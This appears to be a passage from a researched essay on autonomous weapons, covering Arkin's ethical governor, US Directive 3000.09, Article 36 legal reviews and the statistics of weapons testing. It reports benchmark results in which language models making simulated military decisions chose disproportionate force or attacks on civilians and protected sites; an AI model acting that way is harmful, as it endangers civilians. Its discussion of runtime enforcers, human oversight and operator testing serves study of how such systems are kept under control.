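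The system is designed to make stopping an attack easier than forcing one. A single operator can withdraw permission to fire at once, without explanation. Overriding a prohibition takes two authorised people acting separately, and the system then notifies lawyers in the US military and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues thought it might be wiser to leave this override out, so that the system could "only err on the side of not firing". By contrast, the officers who reviewed the names Lavender produced in Gaza said it was much easier to add targets than to refuse them.

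A typed name gives investigators someone to question, but it doesn't show that that person could have foreseen what the machine would do. The 2009 paper recognises part of this problem and also assigns responsibility to the people who write the rules and translate them into code. Its evidence that the advisor works is thin. An experimenter played an inexperienced user and confirmed that the right warnings appeared. The paper left it to later experiments to test whether a tired soldier would read a long series of warnings or click through them.

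### Sharkey's objection

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, thinks the design leaves out the hard part, which is telling a fighter from a civilian. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, calls the governor a "back-end system" that cannot do this itself and depends entirely on information from other systems that nobody has yet built. He argues that better cameras would not be enough, because the machine would also need common sense and a definition of a civilian that a computer can use, and Additional Protocol I mostly lists who is not a civilian.

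Arkin's team largely concedes the point about identification. In their 2012 paper, they assume that machines can identify targets accurately but admit that this was "beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". The two sides disagree about whether it will ever be possible. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) repeats the objection more generally, arguing that somebody or something has to classify a situation before any coded rule can apply to it.

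Sharkey also separates two problems of proportionality. The easy one is how to attack with the least harm, and software can help with it. The hard one is whether to attack at all. In his example, a computer chooses a weapon that kills 50 children at a school instead of 200, but that choice doesn't establish whether killing 50 is acceptable.

In another of the team's simulations, an enemy convoy stops between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor searches for a way to attack that spares both buildings and finds one, but it may kill the people in the taxi. The governor allows the attack because of a table in the prototype that sets how much civilian harm is acceptable for each level of target importance. The table lists even a high level of harm as acceptable for the most important targets.

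The governor produces an answer to the hard question only because a person wrote that answer into a table without knowing who would be in the taxi. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey, concluded that no known ethical governor could do the reasoning needed to judge proportionality. The table resembles the fixed allowance of civilian deaths that Israeli officers described for junior suspects. A fixed number could still protect civilians if it were a ceiling and a commander also had to judge each attack below it.

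*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) raises a more abstract objection, which seems weaker. It constructs dilemmas in which a machine provably cannot meet the moral standards set for it, starting with goals that contradict each other. Arkin's governor avoids many contradictions because it ranks prohibitions above obligations and can always withhold fire, though this sometimes leaves friendly soldiers undefended.

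Sharkey's complaint about language is fairer. He compares the guilt variable to a thermostat, which cuts the heating at a set temperature, and suggests that "weapons disabler" would be a more honest name. The team stated in a footnote that the robot feels nothing, but a minister who hears that a weapon has guilt and compassion is unlikely to have read the footnote.

### The comparison with soldiers

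In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin replies that critics hold machines to the wrong standard. He argues that a machine doesn't need to be perfect, only better than soldiers at obeying the law, and that humanity has a "rather dismal record" in battle. His evidence includes press reports that blamed the drone crew for the deaths at Uruzgan.

Arkin gives several reasons why machines might do better than people. A robot needn't protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure of a target. It doesn't get angry or afraid. It could combine information from more sources than a person can, and it need not interpret new information to fit earlier assumptions. The crew of the USS Vincennes made that mistake when they shot down an airliner. If machines proved better, he says, there might be a moral duty to use them.

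Some legal scholars support parts of this case. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges objections based on machines' lack of human understanding or compassion. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the principle of distinction governs how people use weapons rather than the weapons themselves. On that view, a machine that can't recognise civilians could still be used lawfully where there are none.

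The people who write the machine's orders can still act out of anger, however. Arkin's list of the causes of war crimes includes pressure to produce a high body count. Commanders under that pressure could add obligations or lower the certainty needed to fire, and the governor would consistently apply the new settings. Sharkey adds that bad conduct by soldiers is a reason to train and supervise them better, and does not show that machines would behave well.

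Arkin and Sharkey disagree less than their slogans suggest. Arkin expects machines to outperform soldiers only in narrow situations, "not soon and not easily". He supports a moratorium until the machines meet international standards, while Sharkey wants a permanent ban.

### A wrongful shooting in Afghanistan

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), an account by a former soldier, tests both positions. Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst in August 2009. They were 20 hours into a firefight and had taken casualties. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers.

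The case supports Arkin in one way, because elite troops with air support and good communications still misidentified their own comrades. A computer would not have been exhausted or frightened after 20 hours of fighting. Ramos says the outcome might have been different if AI had combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions.

But by his account, all the information he had supported the same conclusion. If the governor had received those reports as facts, it would have recorded an identified enemy, found no violation of its prohibitions and, under orders to engage attackers, allowed the shot.

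Much would depend on how the software combined the reports. Suppose the odds that the figures were enemies started at even, and each of the three reports was five times as likely if they were enemies as if they were not. If the software treated the reports as independent, the probability would rise to over 99 per cent. But if the snipers and gunners saw enemies mainly because the intercepts had led them to expect some, there is only one piece of evidence, and the probability is 83 per cent. A machine with a threshold of 95 per cent would fire in the first case and wait in the second. Engineers would have to know how far the men had influenced one another, which is hard to establish even afterwards.

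Ramos concludes that machines should inform such decisions but not make them. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close combat, where a child crouching by a road may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. His story is better evidence that machines should inform these decisions than that they should not make them, because human judgement failed on the ridge. But Ramos also told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his, which a machine could not have done.

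### Rule-checking since 2025

Researchers have kept Arkin's idea of a separate program that checks another system's actions. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) translates social, legal and ethical rules into a formal model, which an enforcer uses to keep an autonomous system within bounds while it runs. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose registering AI systems to an identifiable legal person and checking their actions against machine-readable legal documents. For armed forces, the mission plan would become such a document, tied to an accountable officer. This proposal resembles a combination of Arkin's governor and responsibility advisor. Blycha and colleagues list testing it in practice as an open question.

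Other researchers measure how well language models apply the law without a fixed set of coded rules. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) turns targeting law and a US military threshold for acceptable civilian casualties into a benchmark for models that make military decisions. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested models on 136 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of legal compliance, at 92 per cent, while Llama-3.2-3B, a small model designed for portable devices, scored 31 per cent. The gap matters for weapons because a drone cut off from its operator can use only a model small enough to run on the computer it carries, though newer models may do better.

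Disproportionate force accounted for 38 per cent of the violations in *WARBENCH*, attacks on protected sites for 27 per cent, and indiscriminate attacks on civilians for 19 per cent. Even the stronger models sometimes misjudged proportionality when they had to balance several military aims, the kind of decision Sharkey had called the hard problem. A model's readiness to refuse requests did not predict how lawfully it acted when it agreed.

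In December 2024 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2024), announced seven contracts for ASIMOV, a programme meant to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and whether an autonomous system is ready for it. One contractor, Kitware (2024), received $3.9 million to build a benchmark that covers military ethics, the laws of war and the commander's intent. These can conflict, so whoever sets the scoring will have to decide how heavily to penalise a machine for disobeying a commander compared with harming a civilian.

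## US Directive 3000.09 and the approval of autonomous weapons

US policy regulates the officials, engineers and commanders responsible for a weapon, and does not require the weapon itself to carry anything like Arkin's governor. The main document is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and replaced with a new version in January 2023. It is an internal order, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

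The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use in combat. It excludes cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually, and systems that are not weapons, such as Maven.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires weapon designers to make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2012 version used the same phrase.

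Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, but a commander can exercise that judgement by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. A person therefore doesn't have to approve each attack. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons either, and much of it explains how to get one approved.

In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that existing policy required a human "within the decision cycle" to authorise an attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls him "simply wrong" about the directive. When the new version came out, Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office and later co-wrote the automation bias experiments described earlier, told reporters that it "does not prohibit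 the development of any particular weapon system". Breaking Defense, a trade news site, also quotes him calling the update "not a major policy change".

The directive does not define "appropriate". According to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the omission was deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on where and how a weapon operates.

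### Two senior reviews

Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The rule also covers weapons that can switch between semi-autonomous and autonomous modes.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
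| Human judgement | The design makes it possible | The finished system, its controls and its training have demonstrated it |
| Time and area | The design keeps attacks within the limits that commanders intend | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for it | No separate item |
| Failure and tampering | The design reduces the danger | Safeguards are in place, and someone watches for changes that could cause failures |
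| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can correct it quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | They have adequate training and an interface they can understand |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The first review comes fairly late because formal development in smaller programmes begins only after engineers have finished a preliminary design and reduced the main technical risks. By then, they may already have built and tried prototypes. Fielding means making a weapon, even a prototype, available for operational use, but excludes tests and experiments. A trial like the one reported near Bakhmut, in which drones hunted real soldiers, looks like operational use, although an official could try to call it an experiment.

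Approval covers a particular weapon for particular uses. If the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it, it needs both reviews again. Someone has to decide which changes are substantial, and may have to do so often if engineers update the software every few weeks. A working group of lawyers, testers and policy staff can advise on these decisions.

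### Exemptions and waivers

Four kinds of weapon don't need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, as the Patriot does;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means such as jamming against equipment.

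The exemptions for autonomous weapons apply only when the targets are "materiel", meaning equipment. Equipment includes crewed aircraft and boats, so people can still be in danger. The Tornado and the F/A-18 that Patriot missiles shot down in 2003 would both have counted as materiel.

The third exemption was new in 2023, and the case for it is weaker. A slow decision about an incoming missile can kill everyone on a crewed ship, but an uncrewed boat has nobody aboard to save. An automatic gun defending that boat could still kill the crew of a fishing vessel.

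In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. Any of the four officials who conduct the reviews can request a waiver. The 2012 version did not allow a waiver of the legal review. The 2023 version dropped that exception from the waiver clause, but another paragraph still requires the armed services to review the legality of every such weapon. A waiver would therefore leave the legal review in place, but the senior officials would no longer have to check that it was complete.

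Outsiders can't tell how strictly the Pentagon applies the directive. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. Either no programme had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic thought the process had still never been used when the 2023 version appeared. That may have changed since, but DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about which weapons it has reviewed.

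### Duties for designers and trainers

The rules on design, testing and training apply to exempt weapons too. Developers must test a weapon realistically, against opponents who adapt and try to defeat it. They must also protect it from tampering and cyberattack, and ensure the relevant staff can audit its technology and data sources.

The directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. A drone that has lost its link can't get that input, so it has to stop. The 2012 version limited only the time, so the limit on area was an improvement. But the directive sets no maximum for either, so it restrains a drone very little if the commander intends it to search a whole province for a week.

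The interface must report the system's status, provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and be easy for trained operators to understand. Since 2023 it has also had to make clear which actions the operator must take and which the system will take by itself. This would have helped the officer who, by Hawley's account, ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" in 2003 without realising that one would fire.

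The armed services must certify that operators are trained in what the weapon can do and how to exercise judgement in using it. Operators and commanders also have to understand its limitations in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. Patriot crews in 2003 had too little of this kind of training.

The directive requires developers to minimise failures, which it defines as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. It specifies that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking, but it gives no figure for what is acceptable.

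### When the link fails

The 2012 version covered the loss of communications, which jamming now causes in Ukraine. It required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms so that, if communications failed, the weapons could attack only targets that an authorised person had already selected. A drone could finish its attack on a lorry its pilot had marked, but could not search for another one.

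The 2023 version contains no such rule, but a drone designed to choose its own targets when the link fails still normally needs senior review. Its autonomous mode disqualifies it from the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. The old rule was also only a condition of that exemption, so a drone that did not meet it could still have gone through senior review in 2012.

The change could matter more for a drone that was never meant to have an autonomous mode, but whose software sometimes switches to a second lorry after losing sight of the first. The old rule specifically required designers to prevent this when communications failed. Under the current version, they have to rely on the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon and the general duty to reduce failures to an acceptable level.

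### Three invented weapons

| Weapon | Class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| A missile fired at a vehicle the operator has chosen | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A drone that attacks any vehicle of a certain type in an area | Autonomous | Yes, twice, unless it is an exempt defensive weapon |
| A drone that searches an area for people and attacks them | Autonomous | Yes, twice, even if it guards a base |

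The missile needs no senior review even if it locks on after launch, as long as procedures make it as likely as possible that the chosen vehicle is the only target in view when the missile's seeker switches on. This is easier on an empty desert road than on a motorway.

The first drone chooses its own targets because the operator has specified only a type of vehicle. Giving the operator a stop button would not exempt the drone from review if commanders meant to use it for attack. Reviewers could still approve it, and their decision would be much easier if the vehicle were a rocket launcher used only by the enemy's army than if it were a pick-up that many civilians drive.

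An autonomous drone that searches for people to attack always needs senior review or a waiver, but Directive 3000.09 does not forbid it. Reviewers would use the same checklist as for a drone that hunts tanks. The checklist does not specifically require proof that the drone can recognise a civilian or a soldier trying to surrender, although the legal review should cover this. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. If an operator selected each person on video, the drone would be semi-autonomous and would not need senior review.

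In a harder case that Tan describes, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within ten kilometres after 20 minutes, an area of about 314 square kilometres. Unless the drones can tell these tanks from others of the same model, the drones would in practice be searching for a type of tank, which should make them autonomous weapons. Tan wants the Pentagon to settle such cases in the directive's text.

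### The argument over a flexible standard

Human Rights Watch (2023) argues that the new version kept many of the old one's weaknesses, including the waiver. The Harvard clinic objects that neither version makes clear what level of human judgement is appropriate. It also argues that the directive does nothing to curb the spread of autonomous weapons, because it allows sales abroad through the ordinary export procedures.

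Defenders of the flexible standard have a good reason for not fixing a single level of human judgment. A ship under attack by dozens of missiles might not survive if a person had to approve every target, but a standard loose enough for that ship would be far too loose for a drone over a city. Tan says the right level depends on factors such as the weapon's function, its surroundings, the time available and the ways the weapon might fail.

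That argument does not justify keeping the results secret. The Pentagon could publish how it weighs these factors, and could summarise its decisions without revealing technical details. Nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether it has ever rejected a weapon for failing to allow "appropriate" levels of human judgment.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would make the phrase more specific. Liang reports that it would require each system to let operators supervise and intervene, give them adequate monitoring data, and record how it selected targets. The bill would also write the review process into law and create a repository of failures and near misses. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill still doesn't describe what human judgement would look like in practice.

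America's allies use similarly flexible language. Britain's 2022 policy refers to "context-appropriate human involvement", which can mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. NATO's 2021 strategy on AI calls for "appropriate human-machine interaction" and a way to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The American directive is more useful than either in one respect, because it names the officials who must approve a weapon and lists what they have to check.

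### Does the definition miss the software?

Other critics favor greater autonomy and argue that the directive is out of date. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande say that people still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or missile, while the important decisions are moving into software that combines sensor data and assigns targets to many drones at once. They would define an autonomous weapon system as any "agent", including software that directs other weapons, that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. They want the US military to start experimenting with greater autonomy now.

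Without their definition, a developer could claim that each drone merely attacks the target it receives, even though no person chose that target. The definition would not cover software like Maven or Lavender as officials describe it, because a person still approves each attack.

The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence bill goes further. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it would require guidelines for AI systems that recommend or materially influence decisions about using force, including those that develop targets. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, calls this a "big change". It would bring the directive closer to addressing the problem that the officers in Gaza described, where the person approving an attack added little to the computer's suggestion.

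Tan prefers an update over a complete rewrite. He wants clearer examples of existing weapons and an explanation of where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps would fit. The existing definition depends on who selects the target, so it doesn't need replacing. But officials would find it hard to apply when several programs and people each make part of the selection.

### Limits in developers' contracts

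AI companies can try to set their own limits, but on 27 February 2026 the Pentagon rejected the contract terms that Anthropic had refused to drop. The company's limit on fully autonomous weapons was stricter than the directive, which allows such weapons after review.

The rejection makes the government's own rules more important, because it removed a limit that officials could not waive. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) goes too far in treating the rejection as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards, since a government could refuse to give a supplier a veto and still enforce strict rules itself.

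President Trump then made resistance to such limits general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend. Companies also can't materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* notes that a company could not unilaterally withdraw a deployed model even if it had safety concerns.

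The government has a strong argument against letting a supplier suddenly withdraw its software, since soldiers could die if this happened during an operation, and voters can't remove a company's chief executive. The argument is weaker against limits that both sides agree on before deployment, because commanders can plan around those. Suppliers may also know about failures that the military has not found. The government could let them report such failures to the officials who conduct senior reviews, without giving suppliers the power to shut the system down.

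### The 2026 revision and a new command

The June memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered yearly reviews after that. As of early December 2026, the January 2023 version still appears to be the latest public one, though the department may have changed the policy without publishing the new text.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Breaking Defense that 90 days was enough for modest changes but not for sweeping ones. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, warned Defense Secretary Hegseth that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also feared that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause an accident, so that an allied country would close its bases to American forces. Gallego (2026) asked who was working to prevent civilian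 harm from these weapons, a pertinent question given the cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-protection programme.

Reviewers may soon have many more weapons to consider. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys and develops drones, had a budget of $225 million when it began in late 2025. CSIS reports that the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for the group for 2027, about 240 times as much. Much of this could go to semi-autonomous drones that need no senior review. But if even 20 new autonomous weapons a year needed review, officials would have to make 40 decisions, two for each weapon, and would be under pressure to make them quickly.

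On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes as the military's 12th combatant command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. Creating the command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

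The command is supposed to have "service-like authorities", which would give it some of the powers of the Army or Navy. The 2023 directive makes the armed services, Special Operations Command and various defence agencies responsible for designing weapons, testing them and certifying operators. It does not list the new command, which did not yet exist. Unless the Pentagon adds it, the command's leader might be able to develop autonomous weapons without clearly having those responsibilities, although the weapons would still need senior review.

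## Legal review and testing before a weapon is used

Additional Protocol I requires the more than 170 states that have joined it to conduct a legal review of every new weapon, autonomous or not. The American approval process also requires a legal review, even when an urgent waiver is granted. Lawyers carry out the reviews, but when software recognises the targets, they depend on test results, and a convincing test can take thousands of trials.

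### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, defines a means of warfare as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack, and a method as the general way a force uses its weapons, such as sending drones in swarms.

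Buchan concludes that Lavender and the Gospel are means of warfare because they help people choose targets, even if people make the final decision. On that reading, a state bound by the Protocol would also have to review a program like Maven.

Each state decides who does the review. The reviewer can be a standing committee, a single official or even a commander with a legal adviser, though Buchan doubts that a commander in the field could get the technical advice that AI requires. The duty to review begins when a state first studies a weapon, but an early review can be brief. A state that buys a weapon abroad must do its own review rather than rely on the seller's. Reviewers apply all the international law that binds their state, including human rights law, to the weapon's normal or expected use, but they don't have to consider every possible misuse.

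Many states probably ignore the obligation to review new weapons. Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews, and the *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the procedures of only nine. Other states may review weapons without saying so, because governments usually keep reviews secret. They have a fair reason, since a published review could reveal a weapon's weaknesses to an enemy, but secrecy also hides careless reviews.

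Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, suggest that states could explain how and when they review weapons, and against which standards, without releasing the results. Government experts shared some of this information at a meeting Australia convened in Geneva in March 2025, according to the report *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

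### Australia's procedure

Australia has disclosed more than most countries about its legal reviews of weapons. Colonel Damian Copeland, an Australian military lawyer, describes its revised review guide in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024). The traditional review has four steps. Lawyers decide whether the item needs a review, check whether any rule specifically bans or restricts it, check it against the general bans on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately, and apply national policy.

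A drone that attacks any vehicle of a certain type might pass all four steps without anyone checking how often it mistakes a farmer's pick-up for an army one. No treaty bans such a drone, and its explosive charge may be ordinary. Traditional reviews normally leave distinction, proportionality and precautions to the commander and operator, who apply those rules to each attack, but when software chooses the target, there may be no one applying them at that point.

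Australia has therefore added a "functional review" to check whether the software can carry out its part of the targeting lawfully. Reviewers identify the rules that govern each function and obtain performance data. They also decide how much human control the weapon needs and confirm who is responsible for it. Testers run the software through realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations. Copeland wrote in March 2024 that Australia would try out the review over the next 12 to 24 months.

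The review can also continue throughout a weapon's life. Lawyers first tell designers what the law requires, then decide whether the weapon is lawful before anyone uses it in war, and afterwards monitor it in service.

Legal reviews often end in conditional approval. Buchan gives the example of an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately when it drives slowly over stable ground in good weather, but does much worse at speed, on rough ground or in bad weather. A reviewer could approve it with a checklist for commanders that limits its use to the conditions in which it did well. The checklist only helps if commanders still follow it when the weather changes during an operation.

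### Reviews outside the Protocol

The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but both review new weapons. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that customary law requires it. Israel calls reviews the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful weapons, but does not say that they are obligatory.

American lawyers review a new weapon in two stages, according to a US statement quoted in CCDCOE's *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, a reference page from a NATO-accredited research centre. They first ask whether the law of war would prohibit any use of the weapon, and later review the specific operations that use it. Buchan notes that US policy covers weapons and weapon systems but not other means of warfare, so Maven would probably not go through the first stage, although lawyers could still object to a particular strike.

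Goussac and Liivoja argue that even states outside the Protocol have a duty to review weapons, because the Geneva Conventions require every party to "ensure respect" for the law of war. In their view, a government that fields a military AI system without checking whether it can be used lawfully has not taken a reasonable step to prevent violations. This duty would continue after a weapon enters service, which suits software that keeps changing.

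### Three thousand clean trials

A reviewer who wants to know how often a weapon attacks the wrong target needs a number, and a test without any failures provides less reassurance than it seems to. Suppose the weapon has the same chance *p* of a wrong engagement in every trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

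(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

To show with 95% confidence that a weapon's failure rate is below one in 1,000, testers need 2,995 trials without a failure, or about 3,000. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 |
| 300 | About 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
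| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |

The true failure rate may be far lower than the limit, but the test can't show that. If the weapon fails once, testers need about 4,740 trials in total to support the same limit of one failure in 1,000.

The trials also have to include things the weapon might attack by mistake. Testing the software on 3,000 pictures of enemy tanks doesn't measure how often it would attack a bus. If 100 of the 3,000 trials involve buses and the software attacks none of them, the upper limit on its rate of attacking buses is still about 3 per cent.

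Test pictures may also not be independent. Engineers could extract 3,000 pictures from ten drone flights, but all the pictures from one flight share the same light, road and perhaps truck. If each flight counts as only one trial, the upper limit is about 26 per cent.

Even an error rate of one in 1,000 may be too high when most of what the software examines is civilian, as in the invented example for Lavender. If a drone wrongly attacks one in every 1,000 civilian vehicles it examines, and it examines 500 on a flight, the chance of at least one wrong attack on that flight is 39 per cent.

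### When an update restarts the count

At 20 trials a day, 3,000 trials take 150 days. If engineers update the recognition software every month, they will have replaced it four times before the test ends, and the early results will be for an outdated version.

Lawyers disagree about when a change to a weapon requires another review. Buchan thinks only a material change does, so making a drone lighter and more fuel-efficient would not require one, but altering defensive software to attack an enemy's network would. The American directive similarly requires new approval only after substantial changes. Australia's guide, by contrast, envisages reviewing autonomous weapons throughout their lives.

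Buchan's rule is sensible for hardware, and reviewing every minor correction would waste lawyers' time. The rule is harder to apply to retrained recognition software, because engineers often can't tell whether a change is material until they have tested it. New training pictures that help a program find camouflaged launchers might also make it more likely to mistake a grain lorry for one. A reasonable compromise would be to repeat a standard set of tests after every update and hold a full review if the results get worse or the weapon gains a new task. The test set would need regular additions, or engineers could end up improving the software only on the pictures in it.

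The state has to do the legal review even if its lawyers can't get the test results. Goussac and Liivoja point out that private companies hold much of the data and expertise, and may withhold them to protect trade secrets or avoid liability.

### New ground, weather, clothes and tricks

The 3/*n* rule is valid only if the trials are representative of the conditions in which the weapon will be used. Suppose a drone passes 3,000 trials, all on dry farmland, where its true rate of wrong attacks is one in 5,000. An army then uses it in a region where a tenth of its encounters happen in snow. If the rate in snow is one in 50, the overall rate is about one in 460, more than twice the limit of one in 1,000 that the test suggested.

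Terrain and clothing can cause the same problem. A program may have learned to recognise military trucks partly from the desert behind them in its training pictures, and may do worse in a town. Heavy winter coats can hide the features that distinguished soldiers from civilians in summer. Testers can include the differences they think of, but they then need enough trials for each combination of conditions. Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather and two seasons make 24 combinations, which would require 72,000 trials at 3,000 each.

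Deception is harder than weather to account for in statistical testing. An enemy can watch how the weapon behaves and adapt, so no sample of past encounters represents what the enemy will do next. Testers can have a team play the enemy, but a pass shows only that this team failed to fool the software in the time it had.

Armed forces publish few measurements of how their recognition systems perform in new conditions. Maven's early difficulty with tanks in snow is still the best-known example of poor performance in such conditions. An average score can hide this kind of problem. If Maven recognised 60 per cent of tanks in clear weather and 30 per cent in snow, a test with snow in one picture in ten would have given an average of 57 per cent, which would be of little use to a commander fighting in snow.

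More recent legal work treats the general problem as well established. Goussac and Liivoja describe many AI systems as "brittle", meaning that they tend to perform worse when conditions differ from those in the training data. Buchan adds that incomplete, biased or artificially generated training data can make a system unpredictable in unfamiliar places. Neither article measures how much accuracy is lost, so a reviewer must ask for tests in the places where the weapon will be used.

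Buchan also warns that a good test score can be "more luck than judgement" if nobody can explain how the software achieved it. An explanation would help reviewers guess which new conditions are dangerous. Without an explanation, they can restrict the weapon to the conditions it was tested in, keep it under direct human control, or refuse approval.

### Testing the operator and the machine together

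If an approval depends on a person catching the software's errors, testers have to measure how well that person catches them. Suppose a team of operators reviews 2,000 proposed targets over several weeks. The testers know that 100 are wrong, and in 50 other runs they make the target unlawful after the operator has approved it, for instance by having a bus pull up beside it.

| What the test measures | Invented result |
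|---|---|
| Errors caught | The team rejects 80 of the 100 wrong targets |
| Wrongful refusals | The team rejects 95 of the 1,900 correct targets |
| Time needed | 40 seconds for a typical target, but three minutes for the errors it catches |
| Attacks stopped | Operators notice the change in 40 of the 50 runs and stop the weapon in time in 30 |

Testers need all four results because an operator could catch every error by refusing every target, or avoid wrongful refusals by approving every target. A team that needs three minutes to spot a mistake will probably miss most mistakes if its commander sends a new target every 40 seconds. The last row matters for operators who supervise a weapon after launch. These operators noticed the danger 80 per cent of the time but prevented the attack only 60 per cent of the time. If a slow link caused that gap, better training in recognising buses wouldn't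 close it.

These results would also let a reviewer estimate how much the human check adds. If the software is wrong about one proposal in 100 and the team catches 80 per cent of its errors, about one proposal in 500 will be wrong and still get through. That calculation assumes the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Testers who plant obvious errors, such as a yellow school bus among tanks, will overstate the team's ability, because the mistakes the software makes in war may also look convincing to a person. It would be better to plant mistakes the software has made.

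The error rate in a test also affects the result. Operators who have learned to expect one wrong target in every 20 will stay alert. If the software is wrong only once in 1,000 proposals, they may see nothing unusual for weeks, a condition Hawley blamed for much of the trouble with the Patriot. But at that rate, testers would need 100,000 proposals to include 100 errors. They could instead hide a few known errors in the operators' ordinary work over several months, with a safeguard to ensure that no planted target reaches a weapon.

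### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

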